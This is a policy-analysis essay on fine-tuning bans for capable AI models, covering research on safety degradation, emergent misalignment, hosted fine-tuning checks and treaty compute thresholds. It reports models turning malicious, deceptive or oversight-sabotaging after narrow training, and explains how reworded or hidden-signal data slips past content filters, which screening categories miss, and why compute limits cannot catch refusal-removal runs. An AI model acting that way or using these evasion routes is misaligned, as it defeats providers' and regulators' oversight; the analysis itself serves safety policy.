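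The fine-tuning task alone is a poor guide to how much a model's safety training will weaken. In the 2024 experiments by Qi's group, fine-tuning on summaries of chat messages raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, and fine-tuning on database queries raised it to 15.4%. The same two datasets hardly affected Gemma, whose rates ended at 2.0% and 2.8%.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account of when harmless data does serious damage. It suggests looking at how each example would change the model's behavior, as well as at what the example contains. A model might refuse a harmless request, perhaps because the wording looks suspicious. If the training data supplies a normal helpful answer to that request, training replaces a refusal with an answer, just as training on harmful examples does. The question is whether a model that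 learns this from harmless requests will also answer harmful ones.

In one test, researchers added alarming words to ordinary instructions, kept the original harmless answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. When they scattered four such words through each instruction, the model refused 91% of the instructions before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it answered 69% of a separate set of harmful requests. When they put the same four words together at the end of each instruction, the model refused 94% before fine-tuning, but afterward it answered only 5% of the harmful requests.

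The researchers' explanation is that when the words are in a fixed place, the model can learn to ignore whatever comes at the end of an instruction and otherwise keep refusing as before. It can't do this with scattered words, so it becomes less likely to refuse in general. The initial refusals matter too. With a single scattered word, the model refused just 33% of the instructions at the start, and after fine-tuning it answered only 11% of the harmful requests. The researchers ran each combination once, so small differences mean little, but the difference between 69% and 5% is large.

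In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues had a program reword harmless instructions so that the model was more likely to refuse them. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had another model grade the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On one standard set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 after training on the ordinary data, 2.82 after the reworded data and 4.64 after openly harmful data. The other two models showed the same pattern. A widely used content filter flagged none of the reworded examples.

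An average of 2.82 is well below 4.64. In a related test, the fine-tuned model answered 94% of harmful requests without any phrase of refusal, but its average grade was only 2.47. Many of those answers can't have been much use to a wrongdoer.

The ordinary data had almost no effect in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that a similar public dataset noticeably weakened Llama 2. The models, training settings and grading all differ, and the newer experiments used a cleaned version of the data. Zhang's group did find that ordinary database code caused considerable damage in the same Llama-3.1-8B, so newer models can still lose safety training by accident, though ordinary data often does no real harm.

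The account suggests that a poison-control centre, for example, might run into trouble. If its model kept refusing questions about overdoses, the centre would have a good reason to fine-tune it, using a dataset that pairs harmless requests the model refuses with helpful answers. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments used such a dataset, and other datasets that Wang's group built on the same idea had weaker effects. A provider couldn't easily check for the problem by inspecting the centre's data, because the researchers have no way to measure in advance whether a model can fit an arbitrary dataset by a shortcut.

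### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that has little to do with refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tested for it in other fields. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers and asked each copy 44 general questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical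 acts. Every set of wrong answers produced a misaligned model, while the correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder to screen out of training data, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

The researchers then compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks them into about two million features. A handful of features largely controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

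Their explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of character. If fine-tuning rewards bad advice, the easiest adjustment may be to strengthen a character who gives bad advice, which also brings out that character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination. When they strengthened single features, models that had been well behaved gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

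#### How common the effect is

Published rates of misalignment after fine-tuning vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial advice, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used similar bad advice, but half of the training data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models showed a significant effect, at 18%.

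There is no agreed threshold for how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment. In the OpenAI experiments, it appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was wrong. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found it with much less. They trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles images, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated pictures. On a 0-to-100 misalignment scale, the model scored 1.37 before this training, 39.12 when 10% of the data was racist and 70.71 when all of it was. They kept the worst of three answers to each question, which raises the scores. They also report the same figure, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment in the paper, so one of the two may be an error.

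Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces the misalignment but finds that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Differences in answer length also explained most of the improvement that a misaligned model seemed to make almost immediately after a few good examples. The paper finds little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the persona explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that the misalignment varies across questions and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear.

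More realistic training has also produced milder results. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly malicious, though they did deceive more and sabotage oversight more often. Enough groups have produced emergent misalignment to rule out an accident of one dataset, but the high rates come from data built to cause it, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would do to a model by mistake.

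#### Whether a ban would protect more than refusals

Emergent misalignment involves more than the loss of safety training. When OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, a version without refusal training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers, the versions without safety training became considerably more misaligned than those with it. Safety training therefore seems to offer some protection in that case.

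A total ban on fine-tuning would therefore protect more than its stated purpose suggests, because it would preserve both a model's refusals and how it behaves when nobody is asking for anything harmful. That general conduct matters more as people let models act on their own. A narrower rule against removing refusals would miss damage to that conduct, and so would a test that only counted refusals.

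Wang and colleagues returned their misaligned GPT-4o to nearly normal by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. A total ban on fine-tuning would make this repair illegal, along with other safety training. The findings in *An Emergent Mirage* are a reason not to rely on repairs this quick.

### What the mechanisms mean for a rule

A ban on malicious fine-tuning would miss accidents, and it would also be hard to apply to deliberate damage, because harmful training data can look harmless. The reworded data in *Safety Offset Learning* passed a content filter. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and an inspector would have seen nothing wrong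 with the rest. Training on them could still make another model misaligned.

This leaves two workable kinds of rule. One forbids all fine-tuning, whatever its purpose. The other allows some fine-tuning and judges the resulting model, which requires testing its general conduct as well as its refusals. Inspectors with access to the weights might also examine the model's activations. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though ordinary tests still found no misalignment. This could be a useful early warning if it also works on other models, but the sceptical results make that uncertain.

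Neither rule makes the model itself less dangerous. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's activations represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether the model will refuse it. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests barely changed its representation of harmfulness. The fine-tuned model still represents a request for a weapon as harmful, but answers it using knowledge that was already in the weights. A fine-tuning ban preserves the shallow refusal behaviour without removing that knowledge.

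## Hosted fine-tuning services and their checks

Qi's and Zhan's groups removed the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as customers, without access to the weights, by uploading a file to OpenAI and paying for a training run. Outsiders can fine-tune a model with closed weights only through a hosted service like this one, so a ban would shut these services first. The alternative is to keep them running and have the provider check each job, roughly as providers do now. The services have also been shrinking for commercial reasons, and by late 2026 customers could not fine-tune most of the strongest closed models.

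### A job from upload to use

A customer begins with a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. The customer chooses a model and can set the number of passes through the file and how strongly each step changes the model. Training takes minutes or hours. The guide's sample job teaches GPT-4.1 nano to look up the weather in American cities. It makes ten passes, covers 1,700 tokens in all, and finishes in about fifteen minutes.

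The provider keeps the weights and gives the customer a name for the new model to use in requests. Often the only new weights are an adapter. Microsoft's service, which offers OpenAI's models among others, trains with LoRA, according to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Google Cloud lets customers choose an adapter size of up to 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 16 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 models.

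A provider can refuse a customer at five points. The first comes before the customer uploads anything, when the provider decides who may use the service and for which models. Microsoft, for example, offers fine-tuning of GPT-5 only in a private preview.

The provider can screen the data after it is uploaded. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the best model on the service, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer pays nothing and gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI also screens data. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer quotes a message rejecting their data because "too many examples" broke OpenAI's usage policies, which implies that OpenAI tolerates a few. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts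 the bad examples or measures their share of the file, but the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that a count would be the better rule.

The provider also controls the training and could stop it or limit the number of passes through the data. It has to watch for partly trained models, because both services save a usable copy after each pass and keep the last three. Microsoft also lets customers pause a job and use the partly trained model, but only after it has gone through the safety evaluation.

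The provider then tests the finished model. OpenAI's guide lists 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark. If the model gives too many bad answers in any category, OpenAI blocks it from use and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks it if harmful answers exceed a set rate, which customers can't change. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable", and doesn't store the training data for the evaluation. This is good for customers' privacy but would leave a later inspector very little to examine.

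The fifth point at which the provider can apply checks is when people use the model. The provider runs the model for every request, so it can filter inputs and outputs, monitor for misuse, and cut off a customer's access.

### What the checks catch and miss

Training data can pass a provider's checks and still remove a model's refusals. Stanford HAI notes that examples can do this even when moderation tools do not flag them. The provider therefore has to rely heavily on testing the finished model, and that test covers only the behaviour someone thought to include.

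OpenAI's 13 categories are mostly kinds of offensive or dangerous text, such as harassment, hate, sexual content, violence and instructions for self-harm. Weapons and cyberattacks have no category of their own and presumably fall under "illicit" or "advice". No category covers deceit or a wish to control people, which were among the signs of emergent misalignment. Some misaligned models would still fail the checks, since recommending a bank robbery is illicit advice, but a model that had only become more deceptive might pass. Microsoft's four categories are narrower still and omit fraud and malware, two of the subjects on which Qi's group found refusals most fragile. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own tests, which is sensible but doesn't protect against a dishonest customer.

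Reinforcement fine-tuning is harder to screen because the training file may contain no target answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies requests and a grader that scores the model's answers, and that training pushes the model towards higher-scoring answers. A provider would have to examine the grader and rely even more on testing the trained model.

The checks also reject harmless jobs, if customers' complaints are right. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer ran a dataset through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting, and the model flagged nothing. OpenAI's service accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 but refused it for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer repeated an old job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed the safety test that the first had passed. The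 data were questions about data analysis with plans for answering them. A forum reply said the problem was on OpenAI's side and promised that an update would prevent it. These two unverified complaints don't show how often false alarms occur. They suggest that OpenAI had changed its checks without telling customers, which would be a problem if a treaty relied on those checks.

Microsoft's guide also tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. A regulator shouldn't adopt this claim. It may be true of tone or format, but it is wrong about refusals, since ten harmful examples were enough to undermine them in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

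### How the services grew

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). That was too many to check by hand, so the checks had to be automatic.

One of those customers was Indeed, a job-search company that sends people personalised recommendations with an explanation of why each job suits them. Without fine-tuning, every request had to include long instructions. Fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the format, which cut the length of the requests by 80%, and Indeed went from sending less than a million messages a month to about 20 million. Much of the early demand probably came from customers who, like Indeed, paid for training once to avoid paying for long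 instructions in every request.

Larger customers could work with OpenAI's staff. SK Telecom, a South Korean telephone company, had GPT-4 fine-tuned on customer-service conversations in Korean. The model's summaries improved by 35%, and its recognition of what callers wanted improved by 33%. OpenAI did more extensive training for Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, using the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Lawyers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. All these figures come from OpenAI's publicity.

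Harvey's project was much larger than the jobs that remove refusals, and its purpose was to give the model knowledge it lacked. It used about 10 billion tokens, 100,000 times as many as the example job in the first section. If the model had 100 billion weights (OpenAI hasn't published the real size), the rule of six operations per weight per token gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. A compute limit at that level could therefore permit substantial specialist training, while a total ban would stop both Harvey's and Indeed's projects.

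OpenAI next opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to every paying developer, on 20 August 2024, at $25 per million training tokens (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). At that price, three passes through the dataset that Zhan's group used on GPT-4 would cost about $7, compared with the $63 the group estimated in 2023. Cosine, a software company, fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of real programmers at work. Its system solved 43.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, which was the best score at the time. OpenAI later offered fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning for the reasoning model o4-mini.

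Anthropic was more cautious and let customers fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model, and only through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS released a preview in July 2024 and announced general availability on 1 November in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, compared eight AI companies on how they protect their models' weights and what fine-tuning they allow. Five of the eight kept the weights of their best model closed: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published theirs. Only three were listed as selling fine-tuning of closed models, and what they sold differed a good deal:

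- Anthropic's best model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, which was more than a year older.
- OpenAI's was GPT-5, and customers could fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, all from April 2025.
- Google's was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google was therefore the only one of the three to offer fine-tuning of its best model. The institute noted that "safety mitigations are in place" at Google and Anthropic, but didn't say how well they worked. Its entries for OpenAI and Anthropic are now out of date, because both companies' fine-tuning services have since closed or begun to close.

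### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it extended this restriction to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new fine-tuning job.

Customers can keep using the models they have already trained until OpenAI retires the original model, which has happened for many of them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down on 14 January 2027, along with all their fine-tuned versions. A customer who trained a model on the last possible day could therefore use it for about a week through the ordinary service, though OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to keep an old model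 running.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning. In *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, Sawers (2026) quotes the email to developers, in which the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." Nothing he quotes mentions safety. OpenAI's general page on retiring models does mention launching "safer and more capable models", but that line introduces every retirement, including those of old transcription models. The wind-down is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI thinks fine-tuning is too dangerous to sell.

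The stated reason is plausible. Indeed's savings came from shortening its instructions, which matters less once instructions are cheap and models follow them well. The change is still quite a reversal, because in April 2024 OpenAI expected that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. Some customers were also unhappy. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's forum, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money and called fine-tuning the main appeal of its services.

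OpenAI's customers can give up fine-tuning because a better general model arrives every few months, but that might not hold under a compute cap. If an agreement stopped developers from training larger models, customers would have to get more out of the old ones, and fine-tuning is an obvious way to do that. Demand for fine-tuning could well rise again just as the ban came into force.

A ban would also need a rule for existing fine-tuned models. OpenAI is phasing out its customers' fine-tuned models by retiring the base models underneath them, but an agreement that keeps over-cap models in use might never retire those base models. A ban that covered only new fine-tuning would leave the existing fine-tuned models running indefinitely, including any that already refused harmful requests less reliably. States would have to order providers to test these models again or switch them off.

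### What customers can still fine-tune

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, on its own timetable. As of May 2026, it offered fine-tuning of GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and, in private preview, GPT-5. A few weeks earlier, Microsoft (2026) had expanded the service by making o4-mini training available from more than 13 regions at lower prices. In February, davevoutila of Microsoft, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), had promised existing customers that they could keep training the GPT-4o models until at least the end of September and use the resulting models until 31 March 2027. He wrote that these models had hundreds of customers, with trillions of tokens passing through their fine-tuned versions.

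Customers can fine-tune the GPT-4.1 models on Microsoft's service until the originals retire, and may use the results for another year. Microsoft's June schedule listed that retirement for 14 October 2026. If Microsoft kept to the schedule, some customers will be using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 there until October 2027, nine months after OpenAI turns off its own. A state that ordered only OpenAI to stop fine-tuning would not have stopped it on Microsoft's service. A cloud company can hold "closed" weights as well as the developer, so a ban has to bind both.

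Hosted fine-tuning of Claude appears to have ended. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that customers could still fine-tune Claude through Bedrock, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* contradicts him. Claude 3 Haiku was the only Claude model in the Future of Life Institute's entry, and AWS moved it to "Legacy" status in its main regions, including all the American ones listed, on 10 March 2026. AWS allows no new fine-tuning jobs on models with that status. It withdrew the model from those regions on 10 September and moved it to Legacy status in the remaining listed regions in October.

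Google is the main exception to the retreat. Google Cloud still offered fine-tuning of Gemini in June 2026, though apparently only for the older models. In *Allowlist request*, a customer asked Google for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because only the 2.5 models appeared in the menu, and the customer understood the newer model to be in a restricted preview. This is one user's account, but other providers have also withheld their newer models from fine-tuning.

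| Provider | Closed models customers have been able to fine-tune | Position in 2026 | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | No new customers since 7 May; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 | GPT-5 and later not offered |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini | On offer in May; several models due to retire in the autumn | GPT-5 in private preview only |
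| AWS | Claude 3 Haiku | No new jobs since March in the main regions | No later Claude model offered |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models | Still on offer in June | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite apparently restricted |

According to Google's documentation, when customers fine-tune a Gemini model that can reason before it answers, the training omits the reasoning. Google suggests turning reasoning off, or nearly off, when using the fine-tuned model. If part of the model's safety comes from thinking about a request before answering, a customer who follows this advice loses that part regardless of the training data. This is an inference, and Google does not appear to have published a test of it.

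### Services that train open-weight models

Some of the demand has moved to models with open weights. By May 2026, Microsoft's service also offered fine-tuning of four such models: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a similar service for Llama 3.1 and other models, with a choice between training an adapter and full fine-tuning. Google also offers distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger model's answers.

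It is hard to say how far demand has moved, because providers don't seem to publish comparable figures. Sawers quotes two people in the industry who doubt that most of it has moved. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, thinks companies are giving up on fine-tuning because it is expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss, of the software company Arize, thinks a few firms with their own chips and specialists, such as Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, while everyone else adjusts the software around the model. Sawers wrote his article for his employer, Tessl, which sells that kind of software, so both have an interest in this view, but it does match the reason OpenAI gave.

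A hosted service's checks do more to enforce a ban when the model's weights are closed. If OpenAI rejects a fine-tuning job on GPT-4.1, the customer can only take it to Microsoft, whereas a customer whose Llama-3.3-70B job is rejected by Microsoft can download the weights and train the model on rented chips. Checks on a hosted open-weight service still stop careless customers and make the rest easier to trace, but they can't protect the model's refusals from someone determined to remove them. Llama-3.3-70B is the same size as Llama 3 70B, so it is probably over the strictest proposed cap as well.

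### Defences during and after training

Besides accepting or rejecting fine-tuning jobs, a provider that keeps its service open can change the training itself, repair the model afterwards, or add instructions when people use it.

The simplest change to the training is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's file. The 2023 experiments by Qi's group showed that this helps much more against harmful examples than against the side effects of ordinary data. That is disappointing, because providers most want to help honest customers with ordinary data. The later methods that Zhang's group tested also wore off with more passes over the data, and customers often choose how many passes to run. A provider that relies on mixing should probably set that number itself.

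The penalty on the first few tokens of an answer, described in the previous section, did much better. A provider could apply it to every job without the customer's cooperation, but the published test used small open-weight models, not a commercial service.

Adding a safety prompt is cheaper than either, since it involves no training. The provider puts a standing instruction before every request, reminding the model to refuse harmful ones. But fine-tuned models are sensitive to such instructions. Microsoft warns its customers that a model may not perform as expected unless they use the same standing instruction during and after training. A safety prompt added only after training could therefore make the customer's product worse. If the prompt is also present during training, it could become less effective, because the model might learn to answer in the customer's way despite the prompt. Safety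 prompts seem best suited to undoing accidental damage, since a model trained on openly harmful examples has learned to comply with the requests that the prompt is meant to block.

A provider could try to repair the model with another short round of training after the customer's. Training on 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment in OpenAI's misaligned GPT-4o, and a round that small would be cheap enough to run after every job. That experiment repaired broad misalignment, though, and doesn't show that refusals would return as readily. OpenAI and Microsoft also let customers fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, so the provider would have to repair the model again after each round. It would also have to check that the repair hadn't spoiled what the customer paid for.

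None of these defences reduces harm to the original model's level in every case. They are most useful for the many customers who mean no harm, and a provider that used them would still want to test the model after fine-tuning.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Fine-tuning changes or adds to a model's weights, but not the separate software that checks requests and answers. Even if a customer's training data remove every refusal from GPT-4.1, OpenAI's filters and monitoring are unchanged. These separate checks are the biggest difference between a fine-tuned closed model and a fine-tuned open one.

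OpenAI uses several of these safeguards. When it launched fine-tuning of GPT-4o, it promised to keep running automated safety tests on customers' models and to monitor how people used them, so a model that passes the first test can still fail later. It also runs safety checks on all its own models, including fine-tuned ones, and may restrict or block users whose biology or chemistry activity looks suspicious.

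OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes the process for GPT-5 in more detail. A classifier sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and sends a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. The description covers the standard GPT-5 and not customers' fine-tuned models, but the method does not depend on the model refusing requests.

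Losing refusals is serious in a hosted model but not disastrous, because the filters still catch some harmful requests. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the filters catch 90% of the rest, 1% get through. If fine-tuning then removes the refusals, 10% get through, compared with nearly 100% if there were no filters either. These figures are invented, and in practice the requests that get past a model's refusals may also be the ones that get past a filter.

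Monitoring also lets a provider judge customers by their behaviour over time, while screening relies on a single file. For example, the provider can see that a model supposedly trained for customer support is getting a stream of questions about toxins. But a week of warnings may be too long if the model's first answer is dangerous.

### Screening compared with a ban

Suppose customers submit 300,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are attempts to remove refusals. The total is in the range OpenAI reported for the first eight months of its fine-tuning service, and the other numbers are made up. If the checks catch 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly reject 2% of the rest, they let 10 bad jobs through and block about 6,000 legitimate ones. A ban would stop all 100 bad jobs but also block all 299,900 legitimate ones.

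Whether a ban or screening is better depends mainly on how much damage one of those ten models could do. They are still behind the provider's filters, and the provider can switch them off. If the underlying model is small and has little dangerous knowledge, ten failures are tolerable, and a ban would be an excessive way to prevent them. If the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a single failure might be too many, and no published figure for today's checks is good enough to rule one out. This favours a ban for the most capable models and screening for the rest. Providers are already close to that arrangement, mostly by selling fine-tuning of older and smaller models, although Google's offer of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that they are not obliged to.

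Accidental damage to safety training changes the comparison somewhat. If ordinary data noticeably weakened refusals in one job out of twenty, about 15,000 models would be affected, far more than attackers could plausibly produce. Testing the finished models should find many of these cases because nobody is trying to hide the damage, and the provider could repair those models instead of rejecting them. A total ban would also prevent these accidents, but screening and repair might prevent most of them while keeping the service open.

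A ban is much easier to run than screening. It doesn't require listing harms, setting pass marks or deciding whether a data analysis plan is dangerous. OpenAI turned away new customers on the day it announced the change and gave existing customers eight months. Proving to other countries that a service is closed is harder. Screening needs constant maintenance, and somebody has to check how the provider does it, since a provider that earns money from each job has a reason to set lenient thresholds.

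Neither arrangement restricts the provider's own fine-tuning. OpenAI's notice closes the self-serve platform to customers, but the company's staff can still fine-tune GPT-4.1 without uploading data, passing a screening or having outsiders test the result.

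## How the prohibition could be worded

A ban that also bound the developer's own staff would have to define what nobody may do to an over-cap model. The nearest existing text is MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, which limits the size of fine-tuning runs. A size limit makes sense for preventing capability gains, but people could remove a model's refusals with runs far below it. Other wordings avoid this problem, though most have trouble with techniques that change a model's behaviour without clearly being fine-tuning.

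### MIRI's limits on post-training

Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning as training, whatever its size or purpose, because their definition covers any optimisation of a model's parameters (its weights and similar numbers) by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". What a developer may do depends on the computation:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without reporting it.
- Above 10²² FLOP, the developer must report its code, data and estimated FLOP, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
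- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is illegal. The limit for training a new model is 10²⁴.

MIRI gives the same three numbers in its short summary of the draft.

Classing all training of older models as post-training closes a loophole. Otherwise, a developer with a half-trained model could resume pre-training after the agreement took effect and use up to another 10²⁴ FLOP to train it.

The limits are meant to stop capability gains without restricting small users. A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist wouldn't exceed the limit by accident. Models trained from scratch with that much compute have also seemed harmless so far.

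Even for this purpose, the wording has two weak points. First, the limits apply to each run, and the definitions don't add up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could carry out hundreds of runs just below 10²² FLOP without asking anyone, unless a court treated them as a single run. Second, better methods get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If fine-tuning improved that fast, a run of 10²³ FLOP could do after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²³. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately, for thirty days, in an emergency.

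### Why a limit on run size can't protect refusals

Of the six operations per weight that training takes for each token, roughly two run the model and four work out the corrections. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model of 70 billion weights on 100 harmful examples of 500 tokens each, with five passes. That is 250,000 tokens in all:

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 250,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

MIRI's reporting threshold is about 95,000 times higher, so someone could train this model on about 24 billion tokens before having to report it. Even OpenAI's legal training for Harvey, estimated earlier at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, would fall below the threshold.

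Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't fix this. To cover the hundred-example fine-tuning job, the threshold would have to be around 10¹⁷ FLOP. Running the same model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so 10¹⁷ FLOP is also enough to process about 700,000 tokens of ordinary use. A popular service processes that many very quickly, so an inspector who measured only computation could not detect the job. Training on ten examples would need a tenth as much computation. Training an adapter reduces the amount by roughly another third, because it doesn't require computing gradients for the frozen weights. And a person who edits the weights directly to disable refusals doesn't need a training run.

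### How other treaties and laws treat modified models

Other draft treaties mostly don't address fine-tuning. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* doesn't define it. The treaty would require states to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. If that includes existing systems, nobody could legally run a model above the cap, so a rule against fine-tuning one would be unnecessary. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow appropriate safeguards, but the treaty doesn't specify what someone who fine-tunes such a model has to show.

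Researchers also disagree about what a compute threshold should count. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, some would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even the compute used to run the model. Aguirre's cumulative count would prohibit even a ten-example fine-tuning job on a model already over the cap, because it includes all the compute used to train the model, not just the compute used in that job. In practice, this amounts to a total ban on fine-tuning models over the cap.

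#### The European Union

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that under the EU's AI Act, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but that the Act leaves unclear when the people who do this become subject to the rules for providers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to clarify this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

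Llama 3 70B took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and a third of that is 2 × 10²⁴, about 19 million times the compute used for the hundred-example job. The test also becomes more lenient as models get bigger, though there is no sign that removing a bigger model's refusals takes proportionally more examples. Someone could modify a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using over 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming a provider. That is more compute than MIRI would allow for training a new model from scratch.

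Many developers don't publish how much computation they used. For such cases, the guidelines have substitute figures, which are a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Modifications that cross the one-third threshold are still legal, but anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model to that extent must document the changes and the new data. If the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that come with that status, including notifying the Commission. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that an original developer that fine-tunes its own model never creates a new model, however large the run. The developer keeps its existing duties, but the one-third test doesn't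 constrain it.

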